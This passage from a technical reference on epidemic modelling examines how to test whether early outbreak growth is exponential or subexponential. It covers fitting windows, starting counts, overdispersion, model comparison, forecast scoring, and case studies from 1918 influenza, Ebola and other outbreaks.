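Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, studied whether a forecaster can recognise an approaching peak during a lockdown. They added a group of confined people to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter and leave this group at different constant rates. If confinement is strong enough, the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 and the epidemic peaks. If it is weaker, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again at a lower rate, until too few susceptible people remain to sustain it.

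The curves for both epidemics bend downwards at first on a logarithmic axis, so the bend doesn't show that the lockdown will succeed. Castro and colleagues fitted the model to active COVID-19 cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March 2020. It matched the data well, but the range of plausible forecasts included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. They estimated a 26% chance that confinement would produce a peak.

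Active cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, and the estimate was based on the earlier measures continuing.

Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with complete, noise-free data from a simulated epidemic in which confinement was too weak to produce a peak. When they fitted the model to the growing phase, it still gave a wide range of forecasts and a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. Perfect data could in principle determine the parameters, and therefore the epidemic's future course, but the fitting method allowed for random error even though the data had none. The result therefore shows how strongly the forecast depends on small differences in the fit.

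Phenomenological curves with a final size can hide this uncertainty. A generalised logistic or Gompertz curve always levels off, so a forecaster who fits one to the epidemic with weak confinement will predict a peak even though growth is about to resume. Castro and colleagues also note that these curves can't reproduce the months-long plateaus in cases in Spain and Italy.

Including data from after the peak improved forecasts only for a short time. When Castro and colleagues fitted their model to Spanish data up to 18 April, actual cases diverged from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. Even with three more weeks of data, the predicted date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months.

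## How a growth assumption is tested against outbreak data

Nobody knows the true growth equation of a real outbreak, so a forecaster has to test the exponential assumption against case reports. A full test has five steps. The forecaster chooses a case series and a fitting window, fits each growth model to incidence with a stated assumption about random error, and compares the fits. The forecaster then finds which values of p are consistent with the data, and compares each model's forecasts with later cases not used in the fit.

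### A rule based on disease generations

Viboud and colleagues used a fixed rule for all but the last step. They started each series at the first observation of a continuous rise in cases. They fitted the generalised-growth model to three to five disease generations of data, using the least-squares method described earlier for reproduction numbers. They fixed C(0) at the first observation and used 200 simulated Poisson series to calculate confidence intervals. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the count in a week with 100 expected cases typically varies by about 10.

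They compared the model with an exponential curve using an F test. Let S₁ be the sum of the squared gaps between reported and fitted incidence for the exponential curve, S₂ the same sum for the generalised-growth curve, and n the number of counts. Then

F = (S₁ − S₂)/[S₂/(n − 2)]

A large F means that letting p vary improved the fit by more than chance would explain. Viboud and colleagues used a significance level of 0.1, so when growth is exponential, the test wrongly rejects it one time in ten. With ten counts, F has to exceed about 3.5 to reject exponential growth.

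The F test in this rule assumes that every count has the same scatter, but the simulated series have more scatter when counts are higher. Viboud and colleagues also repeated the test as the window lengthened. A forecaster who treats a significant result at any window length as evidence against exponential growth will reject it more than one time in ten, even when growth is exponential.

### The starting count

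Fixing C(0) at the first observation can cause a larger error. When incidence grows exponentially, cumulative cases equal incidence divided by the growth rate. An outbreak that grows at 0.2 per week has therefore had about 50 cases by the time it reports ten a week. If the series starts in that week, C(0) is set to 10 instead of 50. The per-capita growth rate then seems to start at 1 per week instead of 0.2 and to fall as new cases outnumber the 40 left out, which makes exponential growth look subexponential.

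The choice of C(0) can greatly affect the result. For example, when eleven weekly counts rise exactly exponentially from 10 to 74, the best generalised-growth fit with C(0) fixed at 10 has a p of about 0.7, and F is above 100. With C(0) set to 50, or estimated from the data, the exponential curve fits perfectly.

This error disappears if the series begins with the outbreak's first case, as it did in Chowell and Viboud's simulations. A series that begins with a continuous rise may leave out earlier cases, so some published estimates of p could be too low. The size of the error depends on how many cases came before each series.

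### What else can bend the curve

Champredon and Earn raised several other objections in a comment on Chowell and colleagues' 2016 review of this work, and illustrated them with daily influenza cases in Mexico from 11 March to 29 April 2009. One set of fits began on day 11 and ended between day 16 and day 45. Another began on day 33, chosen by eye as the point when the outbreak was no longer likely to die out, and ended between day 38 and day 45. The estimates of r and p depended strongly on the fitting window.

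The generation rule would exclude some of these windows. With influenza generations of three to five days, days 11 to 16 cover two generations at most, and days 11 to 45 cover at least seven. But the window from day 33 to day 45 roughly satisfies the rule, and the rule still allows a forecaster to start a few days earlier or later.

Chance is one reason the early days are unreliable. In the SIR example with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 per day, an outbreak that starts with one infectious person dies out two times in three. Researchers mostly study the outbreaks that survive, which tend to have grown unusually fast at first by chance. They average 7.4 infectious people on day 10, 22 on day 20 and 60 on day 30. That is 7.4-fold growth in the first ten days, 3.0-fold in the next ten and 2.7-fold in the last ten, which looks like subexponential growth even though the transmission rate is constant.

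Champredon and Earn also point to overstretched surveillance. Suppose true incidence doubles every week, from 20 to 40, 80 and 160 cases, but a health service that can process at most 100 cases a week records 17, 29, 44 and 62 of them. Growth in recorded cases slows from 71% to 52% and then 41%. A fall in the share of cases recorded doesn't always have this effect. If the service recorded 16, 24, 36 and 54 cases, the share would fall from 80% to 34%, but recorded cases would still grow exponentially, by 50% a week. Recorded growth slows only if the share falls by a larger factor each week than the week before.

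While an outbreak is under way, late reports also make growth seem to slow at the end of the series even when it hasn't, because the most recent weeks are the least complete. If surveillance improves during the outbreak, growth looks faster than it is. Viboud and colleagues acknowledge that changes in case definitions or detection could distort their estimates.

The last source of bending is the shortage of susceptible people as an outbreak matures. In a logistic outbreak that has reached a share x of its final size, the value of p that best describes growth at that moment is

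1 − x/(1 − x)

Under logistic growth, the slope of log incidence against log cumulative cases, which p estimates, is 0.95 when the outbreak has reached 5% of its final size, 0.75 at 20% and zero at the peak. A window that runs up to the peak will therefore give a p below 1 even if growth was exponential at first. *Assessing the relationship between epidemic growth scaling and epidemic size*, a study of local Ebola outbreaks, used windows from onset to peak to get as much data as possible, then repeated the analysis with windows that ended one to three weeks earlier, which is an essential check. Champredon and Earn suggest building the later slowdown into the fitted model, as the logistic equation does. The generalised logistic model would do this, but the forecaster would then have to estimate the final size, K, which is hard to do from early data.

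### Cumulative counts and false precision

Some forecasters fit their models to cumulative cases, which give a much smoother curve than weekly incidence. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) tested this practice on simulated epidemics. They used a stochastic SEIR model, in which chance affects who infects whom, with an R0 of 1.4, ten initial infections and a population the size of Guinea's. They set the share of cases reported at 20% and generated 500 series of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise.

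They then fitted a deterministic version of the model, which gives the same curve every time for the same parameters. The estimates of R0 were about right on average with both weekly and cumulative counts, but with cumulative counts the 99% confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time. Ma and colleagues had found the same kind of overconfidence with cumulative deaths.

King and colleagues also fitted both versions to real Ebola reports from 2014, which helps separate two possible causes of the overconfidence. For Liberia, the stochastic and deterministic models both gave an R0 of 1.9 (95% interval 1.7 to 2.2) when fitted to weekly counts, and 2.0 (1.9 to 2.1) when fitted to cumulative counts. So the interval narrowed because of the cumulative counts, not because the model left out chance.

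Leaving out chance, as a deterministic model does, matters more for forecasts. In a stochastic model, a few extra infections this week lead to more next week, so the range of possible outcomes widens further into the forecast.

All these models grow exponentially while nearly everyone is susceptible, so the study doesn't test the exponential assumption itself. But if such a test used a falsely precise estimate of p, the interval would be too narrow and would exclude p = 1 too often.

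King and colleagues also show how to check whether either of two competing models describes the data well. They simulated 500 epidemics from each fitted stochastic model and compared them with the real reports. In Guinea and Liberia, real incidence changed more smoothly from week to week than in almost all the simulations, so the SEIR model was missing something. The researchers suspected that transmission was concentrated in shifting local hotspots. The model for Sierra Leone passed this check, but its fit was less convincing under stricter ones. An F test can't reveal such a problem because it only compares two models with each other.

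King and colleagues conclude that forecasters should never fit models to cumulative counts when they have counts of new cases for each reporting period. But *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2017) used cumulative counts because nothing else was available until late in the epidemic. Reporting errors sometimes made the published totals fall, so subtracting one total from the next would have given negative numbers of new cases. A forecaster in this position could merge neighbouring weeks until every count is positive, though this would lose some detail.

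*A sub-exponential branching process to study early epidemic dynamics* (Zarebski, Moss and McCaw, 2019) fitted a stochastic model with subexponential growth to the series of confirmed cases from the West African Ebola epidemic, and to chains of infection that contact tracers had reconstructed. Both datasets indicated subexponential growth, with consistent parameter estimates. This is stronger evidence than two fits to the same series would be, because a falling reporting rate and an incomplete chain of contacts are unlikely to distort the estimates in exactly the same way.

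### More scatter than a Poisson distribution allows

Real case counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. One household cluster or one late batch of laboratory results can add dozens of cases to a week. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and often describe it with a negative binomial distribution. In the version that King and colleagues use, a week with an expected count of μ has the variance

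μ + kμ²

When k = 0, the distribution is Poisson. King and colleagues estimated k at 0.038 for Sierra Leone and 0.37 for Guinea. If the expected count is 100, the standard deviation is 10 cases under a Poisson distribution, 22 with Sierra Leone's k and 62 with Guinea's.

The gap widens as an outbreak grows. At 400 expected cases, Poisson variation is only 5% of the count, while variation with Sierra Leone's k is still about 20%. Series simulated with Poisson errors would therefore have only a quarter of the real scatter in the weeks that most influence a least-squares fit, and the resulting interval for p would be far too narrow.

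A negative binomial error model helps with overdispersion but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Inference of the generalized-growth model via maximum likelihood estimation* (Ganyani, Faes and Hens, 2020) simulated exponential and subexponential outbreaks with different amounts of overdispersion and counted how often a fitted model identified the wrong type of growth. Overdispersion could lead to wrong classifications even when the fitted model allowed for it.

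One likely reason is that a short series contains too little information to estimate its scatter well. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, found that small samples can make data seem less overdispersed than they are. (Lloyd-Smith's k is the reciprocal of the one above, so it is biased upwards.) A forecaster with ten weekly counts may therefore choose the right distribution and still get an interval that is too narrow.

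Roosa, Luo and Chowell (2019), in *Comparative assessment of parameter estimation methods in the presence of overdispersion*, compared least squares with a method based on the Poisson distribution and found a difference too small to matter in practice. Longer time series reduced both the bias and the uncertainty that overdispersion caused. Using a longer series works best in simulations, where the same equation holds throughout. In a real outbreak, a longer series also includes more weeks in which people have changed their behaviour or susceptible people have become scarcer.

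Even with a good error model, a fit can't test an assumption that the forecaster has already built into it. *Transmission potential of mpox in mainland China, June-July 2023* used negative binomial errors, but it first defined a range of dates as the exponential growth phase. The fit therefore gives a growth rate for those dates but no evidence that growth was exponential.

### Why a closer fit proves little

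The exponential model is nested within the generalised-growth model, as the special case p = 1. The generalised-growth model can produce every exponential curve, so its best fit to the same data is never worse. A closer fit within the window is therefore evidence for subexponential growth only if the improvement is larger than an extra parameter would produce by chance.

The F test is one way to judge this. Another is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

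AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of estimated parameters, and L is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better, so an extra parameter is worth including only if it reduces −2 ln L by more than 2. With only ten counts, the usual correction for small samples raises the required reduction for a third parameter to about 4.3.

The four weekly counts at the start of this reference, 21, 43, 77 and 130, show the limits of this method. With Poisson errors, the exponential curve, which has two parameters (a starting level and a growth rate), fits so well that even a perfect fit would reduce −2 ln L by less than 0.5. The generalised-growth model has a third parameter, p, which adds 2 to its AIC. The exponential model therefore has the lower AIC, whatever the true growth equation is.

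But a forecaster could also fix p at 2/3 in advance, which gives the quadratic curve from the same example. This model also has two parameters, and its AIC is practically the same as the exponential curve's, so the data can't distinguish p = 1 from p = 2/3. The exponential model has a lower AIC than the full generalised-growth model only because it fixes p and so has one fewer parameter to penalise.

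Models that fit the data equally well can have different values of R0. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 modelling publications, suggests that this is partly why studies estimated different R0 values from the same data at about the same time.

### The interval for p and the cap at 1

The interval for p is often more useful to a forecaster than the result of a test. Champredon and Earn warn that even an interval that excludes p = 1 may be wide enough to include values with almost the same consequences as exponential growth.

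The width of the confidence interval for p depends mainly on how much cases multiplied during the fitting window. When growth is close to exponential, p determines how much the incidence curve bends on a logarithmic axis, so ordinary regression formulas can be used to calculate its standard error. For example, a forecaster might estimate C(0), r and p from ten weekly counts, each with a random error of about 20%.

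| Doubling time | Growth in incidence over the window | Standard error of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 512-fold | 0.04 |
| 3 weeks | 8-fold | 0.33 |

A forecaster can easily distinguish p = 0.8 from exponential growth (p = 1) in the faster outbreak. In the slower one, an F test would fail to reject exponential growth about three-quarters of the time or more, even if p were 0.7. Failing to reject exponential growth is therefore weak evidence for it.

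The cap on p adds the downward bias mentioned earlier. If growth is exponential and estimates without a cap would follow a normal distribution around 1 with standard error s, the cap moves the upper half down to exactly 1. The average then becomes

1 − s/√(2π)

or about 1 − 0.4s. In the slower outbreak in the table, this is 0.87. A researcher who averaged p over many such outbreaks would conclude that growth is usually subexponential, although every one of them was exponential.

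The cap on p can't explain all the published results. Viboud and colleagues report a mean p of 0.61 across their outbreaks. If those outbreaks were all exponential, the cap alone would produce this mean only if the standard error were about 1, and most of their intervals are much too narrow for that.

The cap also affects the F test, but in favour of exponential growth. Half of the false rejections would otherwise come from estimates above 1, but the cap makes those fits exponential, so F is zero. A test at the 0.1 level therefore wrongly rejects exponential growth only about 5% of the time, if its other assumptions hold.

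Chowell and colleagues answered the comments on their review in *Early sub-exponential epidemic growth*, a reply on simple models, nonlinear incidence rates and additional mechanisms. *GrowthPredict*, a 2024 software guide by Chowell and colleagues, still restricts p to values from 0 to 1, as does *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, a study of the 2022–2023 mpox epidemic.

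Capping p makes sense in a forecast because, with p = 1.3 and a starting growth rate of 0.1 per day, the curve reaches infinity on day 33. Testing the growth assumption doesn't require extending the curve beyond the data, so a forecaster can let p exceed 1 in the test and then cap it for the forecast.

### Scoring forecasts on later cases

A forecaster can avoid many of these difficulties by fitting both models to the early cases and checking their predictions against later ones. The extra parameter, p, automatically improves the fit to the early cases, but it often makes the forecast worse because a poorly estimated p can put the predictions far from the actual case counts. The exponential model may therefore forecast better when the series is short, even if the true p is somewhat below 1.

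Three measures are useful here. Signed error is the forecast minus the actual count, so a positive value means that the forecast was too high. Averaged over many outbreaks, it measures forecast bias. Interval coverage, used earlier for growth rates, here means the share of forecast intervals that contain the actual count. The weighted interval score combines accuracy and uncertainty in one number, and lower is better. For a forecast with median m and a single 90% interval from l to u, the score for an actual count y is

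[0.5|y − m| + 0.05(u − l) + d]/1.5

where d is the distance from y to the interval, or zero if the interval contains y. The first term penalises a median that is far from the actual count, the second penalises a wide interval, and the third penalises an interval that misses. Forecasters usually include several intervals, each with its own weight.

Suppose the outbreak with the four weekly counts has 500 reported cases in week eight. The next table gives the scores for three forecasts with hypothetical intervals.

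| Forecast for week 8 | Median | 90% interval | Signed error | Interval contains 500? | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, narrow interval | 1,535 | 1,250–1,880 | +1,035 | No | 866 |
| Exponential, wide interval | 1,535 | 480–4,900 | +1,035 | Yes | 492 |
| Quadratic | 405 | 310–530 | −95 | Yes | 39 |

The two exponential forecasts have the same signed error, but the one with the wide interval scores better because its interval reflects how uncertain the forecast was. The wide exponential forecast and the quadratic one would rank equally if judged on coverage alone, although the exponential interval is twenty times as wide.

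A forecast can be too high by any amount but too low by at most the actual count, so a few large overshoots can dominate the average signed error. Large outbreaks can also dominate the average interval score. If error is measured as the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual count, forecasts of double and half the actual count are equally wrong.

Successive forecasts of the same outbreak tend to share errors, so twenty weekly forecasts from one outbreak are much weaker evidence than one forecast from each of twenty outbreaks.

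An exponential forecast can be poor even if early growth was exponential, because people may have changed their behaviour after the forecast date or the outbreak may have been close to its peak. The scores measure how useful each assumption was for prediction, while the interval for p describes growth within the window.

### A fair test of exponential growth

A test would give the exponential assumption a fair chance to win or lose if researchers followed these steps:

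1. Choose the outbreaks by a rule set in advance, and include every one that qualifies. Viboud and colleagues used a convenience sample, so their results can't show how common subexponential growth is.
2. Set the start and length of each window in disease generations before fitting anything, then repeat the analysis with windows that start or end one generation earlier or later.
3. Use new cases by date of symptom onset where possible. Leave out recent weeks that are still incomplete, and record any change in testing or case definitions.
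4. Fit both models with negative binomial errors, estimate C(0) in both, and let p exceed 1.
5. Simulate about 1,000 exponential outbreaks of similar size, with chance in both transmission and reporting. Keep only those that take off, and estimate p for each in the same way. Reject exponential growth only if fewer than 5% of these estimates are as low as the real one.
6. Forecast the next few generations with both models, using only the reports available at the time. Average the scores within each outbreak before comparing outbreaks.
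7. Decide in advance how large a difference in scores would matter, and call the result undecided if the difference is smaller or changes direction with the window.

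## 1918 influenza and other historical outbreaks

San Francisco reported its first case of the autumn wave of pandemic influenza on 23 September 1918. Over the next nine weeks it reported 28,310 cases, including 1,908 deaths, according to *Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations*. Daily counts survive for the whole wave. With a generation interval of about three days, the rising phase covers more than ten generations, so researchers have often used this series to study early growth.

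San Francisco's case counts are far from complete. They imply that 6.7% of cases died, whereas *Transmissibility of 1918 pandemic influenza* (Mills, Robins and Lipsitch, 2004) assumed 2% for American cities. If 2% is right for San Francisco, about 95,000 people caught influenza and the city recorded fewer than a third of them. This undercounting doesn't bias the estimate of p if the city recorded a constant share of cases over time.

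*Robust estimation of the time-dependent reproduction number* starts from weekly totals for the same nine weeks and reconstructs daily counts by fitting an SEIR model. These daily counts are unsuitable for testing a growth assumption because SEIR epidemics grow exponentially at first, so the test would mostly recover the model's own assumption.

### The near-exponential fit for San Francisco

Viboud and colleagues fitted the generalised-growth model to the first 19 daily counts and obtained r = 0.3 and p = 0.98 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.0). With p = 0.98, each doubling takes only 1.4% longer than the one before.

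The window ended before the most obvious causes of slower growth could take effect. If it began on 23 September, it ended on 11 October, a week before the city closed its schools and theatres and two weeks before cases peaked, around 25 October. The logistic curve that Bürger and colleagues fitted to the full series reaches about 400 cases by 11 October, less than 2% of the final total.

Even an interval of 0.91 to 1.0 for p leaves a forecaster with a lot of uncertainty. Fits with a lower p have a higher r, so the lower limit for p goes roughly with the upper limit for r, which is 0.38. Starting from 1,000 cumulative cases, those values give about 12,700 cases after two weeks, while exponential growth (p = 1) at the lower limit for r, 0.27 per day, gives 43,800.

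### Why a second fit gave a lower p

Chowell and colleagues fitted the same model to the same outbreak and reported p between about 0.8 and 0.9. Both studies used least squares and fixed C(0) at the first observation, but they differ mainly in the fitting window. Chowell and colleagues used 14 daily counts for their main estimate, so their window ended around 6 October, when the logistic curve reaches only about 100 cases. A few household clusters could noticeably change the shape of such a short series.

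The reproduction numbers suggest that reported cases rose faster in the five extra days than the shorter fit implied. Chowell and colleagues estimated R at 1.67 (1.43 to 2.08), using a generation interval with a mean of three days and a standard deviation of one day. At that R, incidence grows at 0.18 per day and doubles every 3.9 days. In the 19-day fit, incidence is still growing at 0.26 per day at the end of the window, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.7 days and an R of about 2.1.

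Setting C(0) to the first daily count may also explain part of the gap between the two studies, but only if the series missed earlier cases. If counts grow exactly exponentially at 0.28 per day and C(0) leaves out all earlier cases, the fitted p is about 0.90 with 14 counts and 0.93 with 19, because the missing cases matter less as the total grows.

If the growth rate rises during an outbreak, the best value of p is above 1, but both studies capped p at 1 and so could not detect this. Baltimore's daily reports from the same autumn show a similar pattern. *rtestim*, a 2024 paper on software for estimating reproduction numbers, found that the estimated effective reproduction number rose over the first 30 days and fell below 1 after day 50. A generalised-growth fit with p capped at 1 can't produce a rising reproduction number.

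The virus itself is unlikely to have become more infectious over those weeks. Doctors probably recognised and reported more of their cases once they knew an epidemic was under way, which would make reported cases grow faster than infections. If San Francisco's doctors did the same, growth in infections there may have been slowing while reports grew almost exponentially. The near-exponential fit is therefore good evidence of how reported cases grew, which is what a forecaster has to predict, but weaker evidence of how the virus spread.

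### Other reproduction numbers for 1918

Viboud and colleagues found their result unsurprising, because Chowell, Nishiura and Bettencourt had reported in 2007 that SEIR-type models fitted the San Francisco data very well. The systematic review *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* lists an R of 2.20 (1.55 to 2.84) from the 2007 study, close to the 2.1 implied by the 19-day fit.

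The median R across the 1918 estimates in the review is 1.80, and the middle half of the estimates lie between 1.47 and 2.27. Much of this spread comes from differences in the assumed generation interval. Using the same records of Canadian deaths, one study estimated R at 1.5 with a three-day interval and 2.1 with a six-day interval. For San Francisco, a growth rate of 0.26 per day gives an R of 1.8 if intervals are exponentially distributed with a mean of three days, and 2.8 if every interval lasts exactly four days. This difference is larger than the one between the 14-day and 19-day fits.

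Mills and colleagues estimated R for 45 American cities by fitting an SEIR model to weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza. They first used the three earliest weeks with more than one excess death per 100,000 people and obtained a median R of 2.0, with the middle half of cities between 1.7 and 2.3. They suspected that growth had already slowed within those weeks, so they repeated the estimate with the two consecutive weeks of fastest growth in each city, which raised the median to 2.7.

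The higher value doesn't show that growth was subexponential, because chance would make some weeks look faster than others even under steady exponential growth, and choosing the fastest pair selects those weeks. If expected deaths rise fourfold in a week, from about 10 to 40, random variation alone will often make the observed rise anything from 2.8-fold to 5.7-fold. Mills and colleagues therefore treated 2.7 as an upper bound.

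Researchers still often assume exponential growth for 1918. Foster, Elderd and colleagues (2022) used initial exponential growth rates to compare R0 for influenza in 1918 and COVID-19 in 2020 across 43 American cities. The assumption is reasonable for 1918 if the window is early enough. In *Estimating the reproduction number from the initial phase of the Spanish flu*, however, Chowell, Ammon and colleagues (2007) thought the choice of window important enough to compare several for Geneva's hospital notifications.

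In very small populations, even an early fitting window may be too long. White and Pagano (2008), in *Transmissibility of the Influenza Virus in the 1918 Pandemic*, studied outbreaks in Maryland communities and on two ships. The effective reproduction number fell below 1 after 30 to 40 days in the communities, but after only about ten days on the ships, which is about three generations at the serial intervals they estimated there. A standard window of three to five generations would therefore include the ships' peak, and the fitted p would be low simply because the ships were running out of susceptible people.

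### Death records and city closures

Many places have no case counts for 1918, so researchers use death counts instead. People died about two weeks after infection on average, but some died sooner and others later. This variation can make exponential growth look subexponential at the start of a series of death counts.

Suppose new infections double every week, from 1,000 to 2,000, 4,000 and so on, and 2% of infected people die. A quarter of these deaths occur one week after infection, half after two weeks and a quarter after three. Weekly deaths are then 5, 20, 45, 90 and 180. They rise fourfold, then 2.25-fold, and then double each week, because the first deaths include only the people who die soonest after infection. Mills and colleagues calculated that deaths settle into the correct growth rate within about two weeks of the start of an epidemic. The early distortion hardly affects an estimate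 of R from later weeks, but a test of growth shape that starts with the first deaths could wrongly indicate that the growth of infections was slowing.

Ordinary deaths from pneumonia also distort estimates of epidemic growth. Suppose an epidemic causes 5, 10, 20 and 40 deaths in successive weeks, doubling each week, while five other people die of pneumonia each week. Total deaths are 10, 15, 25 and 45, which rise by 50%, 67% and 80%, so growth seems to accelerate. If a researcher overestimates the ordinary deaths and subtracts seven a week, the remaining 3, 8, 18 and 38 deaths rise by 167%, 125% and 111%, so growth seems to slow.

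*The 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic in Boyacá, Colombia* estimated a growth rate of 0.121 per day from all respiratory deaths and 0.137 from excess deaths. The window for the second estimate also began two weeks later, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference. With a three-day interval, R rose only from about 1.4 to 1.5. An error in the baseline therefore affects R less than p, which depends on how the growth rate changes after the first few weeks.

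Nishiura avoided some of the problems with delays by estimating when people fell ill from when they died. He used daily counts of 8,911 influenza deaths in Prussia between September 1918 and February 1919, along with the distribution of times from first symptoms to death. This puts cases nearer their true dates, but errors in the assumed delay carry over into the reconstructed curve. Researchers should therefore repeat any test of growth shape with several plausible delays.

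City closures also complicate the test, because growth may change from one exponential rate to a lower one when a city closes schools and theatres partway through a fitting window. A generalised-growth fit would represent this as gradual slowing, with p below 1. For case counts, a researcher can end the window at the closure. Deaths respond about two weeks later, so most deaths in the first week after a closure result from earlier infections. The closure is therefore unlikely to explain slower growth in deaths during that week, although people may already have been avoiding crowds.

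### Two comparisons of the same outbreaks

The San Francisco epidemic is the only influenza outbreak in the two main comparisons of growth across diseases. Viboud and colleagues fitted the generalised-growth model to 20 outbreaks and found a mean p of 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Chowell and colleagues fitted it to 21 outbreaks of eight diseases and found a median p of 0.57, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.46 and 0.84.

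The second study doesn't independently confirm the first, because its 21 outbreaks are the earlier 20 plus an 1853 cholera outbreak in Aalborg, Denmark. Thirteen of the 21 are Ebola outbreaks, including 11 from districts in the same West African epidemic, so the averages reflect Ebola more than epidemics in general.

The next table covers the other seven outbreaks that the studies share. The values of p come from Viboud and colleagues, and the reproduction numbers come from Chowell and colleagues, who used slightly different time windows. The number of generations is the time between the first and last counts used to estimate p, divided by the mean generation interval.

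| Outbreak | Counts used for p | Generations covered | p (95% interval) | R (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, San Francisco, 1918 | 19 daily | 6 | 0.98 (0.91–1.0) | 1.67 (1.43–2.08) |
| Smallpox, Khulna, 1972 | 9 weekly | 4 | 0.95 (0.85–1.0) | 1.97 (1.61–2.62) |
| Plague, Bombay, 1905–06 | 9 weekly | 8 | 0.86 (0.68–1.0) | 1.37 (1.19–1.61) |
| AIDS, New York City, from 1982 | 11 yearly | 2.5 | 0.57 (0.57–0.58) | 2.39 (2.37–2.44) |
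| Measles, London, 1948 | 9 weekly | 4 | 0.51 (0.47–0.55) | 1.31 (1.26–1.36) |
| HIV/AIDS, Japan, from 1985 | 11 yearly | 2.5 | 0.50 (0.47–0.54) | 1.40 (1.37–1.43) |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Uruguay, 2001 | 11 daily | 2 | 0.42 (0.27–0.58) | 1.77 (1.33–2.44) |

The intervals for influenza, smallpox and plague all include exponential growth. The evidence for subexponential growth outside Ebola therefore comes from four outbreaks, and each has a weakness.

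Measles was already circulating in London before the window began, so the first weekly count was much smaller than the true number of earlier cases. An R of 1.31 with a fixed two-week interval corresponds to exponential growth of 0.135 per week. If nine weekly counts grew at exactly that rate and C(0) were fixed at the first count, the fitted p would be about 0.5, close to the published estimate of 0.51. The real counts may still have grown subexponentially, but this value of p isn't evidence that they did.

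The foot-and-mouth series counts infected farms and covers only two generations. Viboud and colleagues suggest that animal movements, earlier immunity and possibly control measures slowed the outbreak. Two generations are too few to tell these causes apart, or to distinguish any of them from an unusually fast start.

The AIDS windows span ten years but cover only two and a half generations. The New York window used for R is even shorter, with eight yearly counts. With yearly data, the start or end of the window can't be moved by less than a quarter of a generation, and diagnosis and behaviour also changed during those years. But the AIDS result has other support, since Colgate and colleagues found cubic growth in much more detailed national reports. Cubic growth corresponds to p = 0.67, fairly close to the 0.57 for New York.

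The interval for New York, 0.57 to 0.58, is narrow because case numbers were large and the Poisson method does not account for changes in reporting.

Viboud and colleagues concluded that subexponential growth is especially common for diseases that are not airborne. This is plausible because close-contact diseases are more likely to spread within clusters, but the non-Ebola outbreaks don't support it. Measles is airborne and has one of the lowest values of p in the table, while smallpox, which Viboud and colleagues say spreads mostly by close contact, has one of the highest. The table has only one outbreak of most diseases, so differences between diseases can't be separated from differences between places, years and surveillance systems.

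### Four models fitted to 37 outbreaks

Bürger and colleagues compared the logistic and Gompertz models with their generalised versions, which add the exponent p. They fitted all four to 37 series, 25 of them from Ebola outbreaks. Unlike the two studies above, this one used each complete series, which usually included the peak and decline. They ranked the models by the root mean squared error (RMSE) between reported and fitted incidence.

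The generalised logistic model had the lowest error in 30 series and the generalised Gompertz model in the other seven. But RMSE doesn't penalise the extra parameter, so the simpler models could at best tie. The logistic model tied in four series and the Gompertz model in two.

AIC, calculated from the published errors, gives a fairer comparison. For a least-squares fit to n counts, it equals n ln(RMSE²) + 2k, apart from a constant, where k is the number of parameters.

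| Model | Parameters | Series with lowest RMSE, including ties | Series with lowest AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Gompertz | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Generalised logistic | 3 | 30 | 21 |
| Generalised Gompertz | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The generalised logistic model still ranks first most often, but in 21 series instead of 30, and a model without p ranks first in 13. Even this comparison probably favours the models with p too much, because it treats the error in each count as independent, when in practice a curve that is too low one week is often too low the next.

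When only the two simpler models are compared, the Gompertz model has the lower error in 27 of the 37 series. Its per-capita growth rate falls from the start, so the better fit may reflect early slowing, but it may also reflect the shape of the decline. Gompertz curves decline more slowly than they rise, while logistic curves are symmetrical. A Gompertz curve can therefore fit better because the outbreak had a long tail, even if early growth was exponential. The generalised logistic model has the same ambiguity, since a lower p also makes the peak occur at a smaller fraction of the final size.

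Estimates of p are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the fitting window and the model. For London measles, p is 0.51 in the early-growth fit and 0.75 in the generalised logistic fit to the full series. For Japan's AIDS epidemic, the values are 0.50 and 0.77. The two 95% intervals for measles, 0.47 to 0.55 and 0.75 to 0.76, don't overlap. Each interval allows for random variation around one curve, but not for the choice of window or model.

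In the generalised Gompertz model, p = 1 gives ordinary Gompertz growth, which slows immediately. Fits of this model gave p = 1 in 24 outbreaks. Forecasters can't use these fits as evidence for an exponential early phase, although Bürger and colleagues interpreted them that way. The generalised logistic model gave p = 1 in only four outbreaks.

The evidence is clearer for San Francisco, the only one of the 12 outbreaks other than Ebola for which the generalised logistic fit gave p = 1. The logistic model's error was 137 cases per day, compared with 387 for the Gompertz model. A curve that starts to slow immediately therefore describes this outbreak badly. This finding uses far more data than the 19-day fit and supports its result.

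The published interval for San Francisco seems to contradict this. Bürger and colleagues report a best fit of p = 1 but a 95% interval of 0.627 to 0.663. The parameters reported with the interval produce a curve that peaks at about 740 cases a day, whereas the best-fitting curve peaks at about 1,890. The fitting routine probably stopped at a poor solution when it estimated the interval, so the best fit is more credible.

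Two other series need caution. Bürger and colleagues list 70 yearly counts for AIDS in New York between 1982 and 2002, which is only 21 years. Their fitted final size of about 1,060 cases is also far too small for that epidemic, so the series is probably mislabelled. The Uruguay series has 27 daily counts, although Chowell and colleagues place the peak at the 33rd. If the series ended before the peak, it contains little information about the final size, which would explain why the logistic and generalised logistic estimates are so far apart, at about 21,000 and 95,000.

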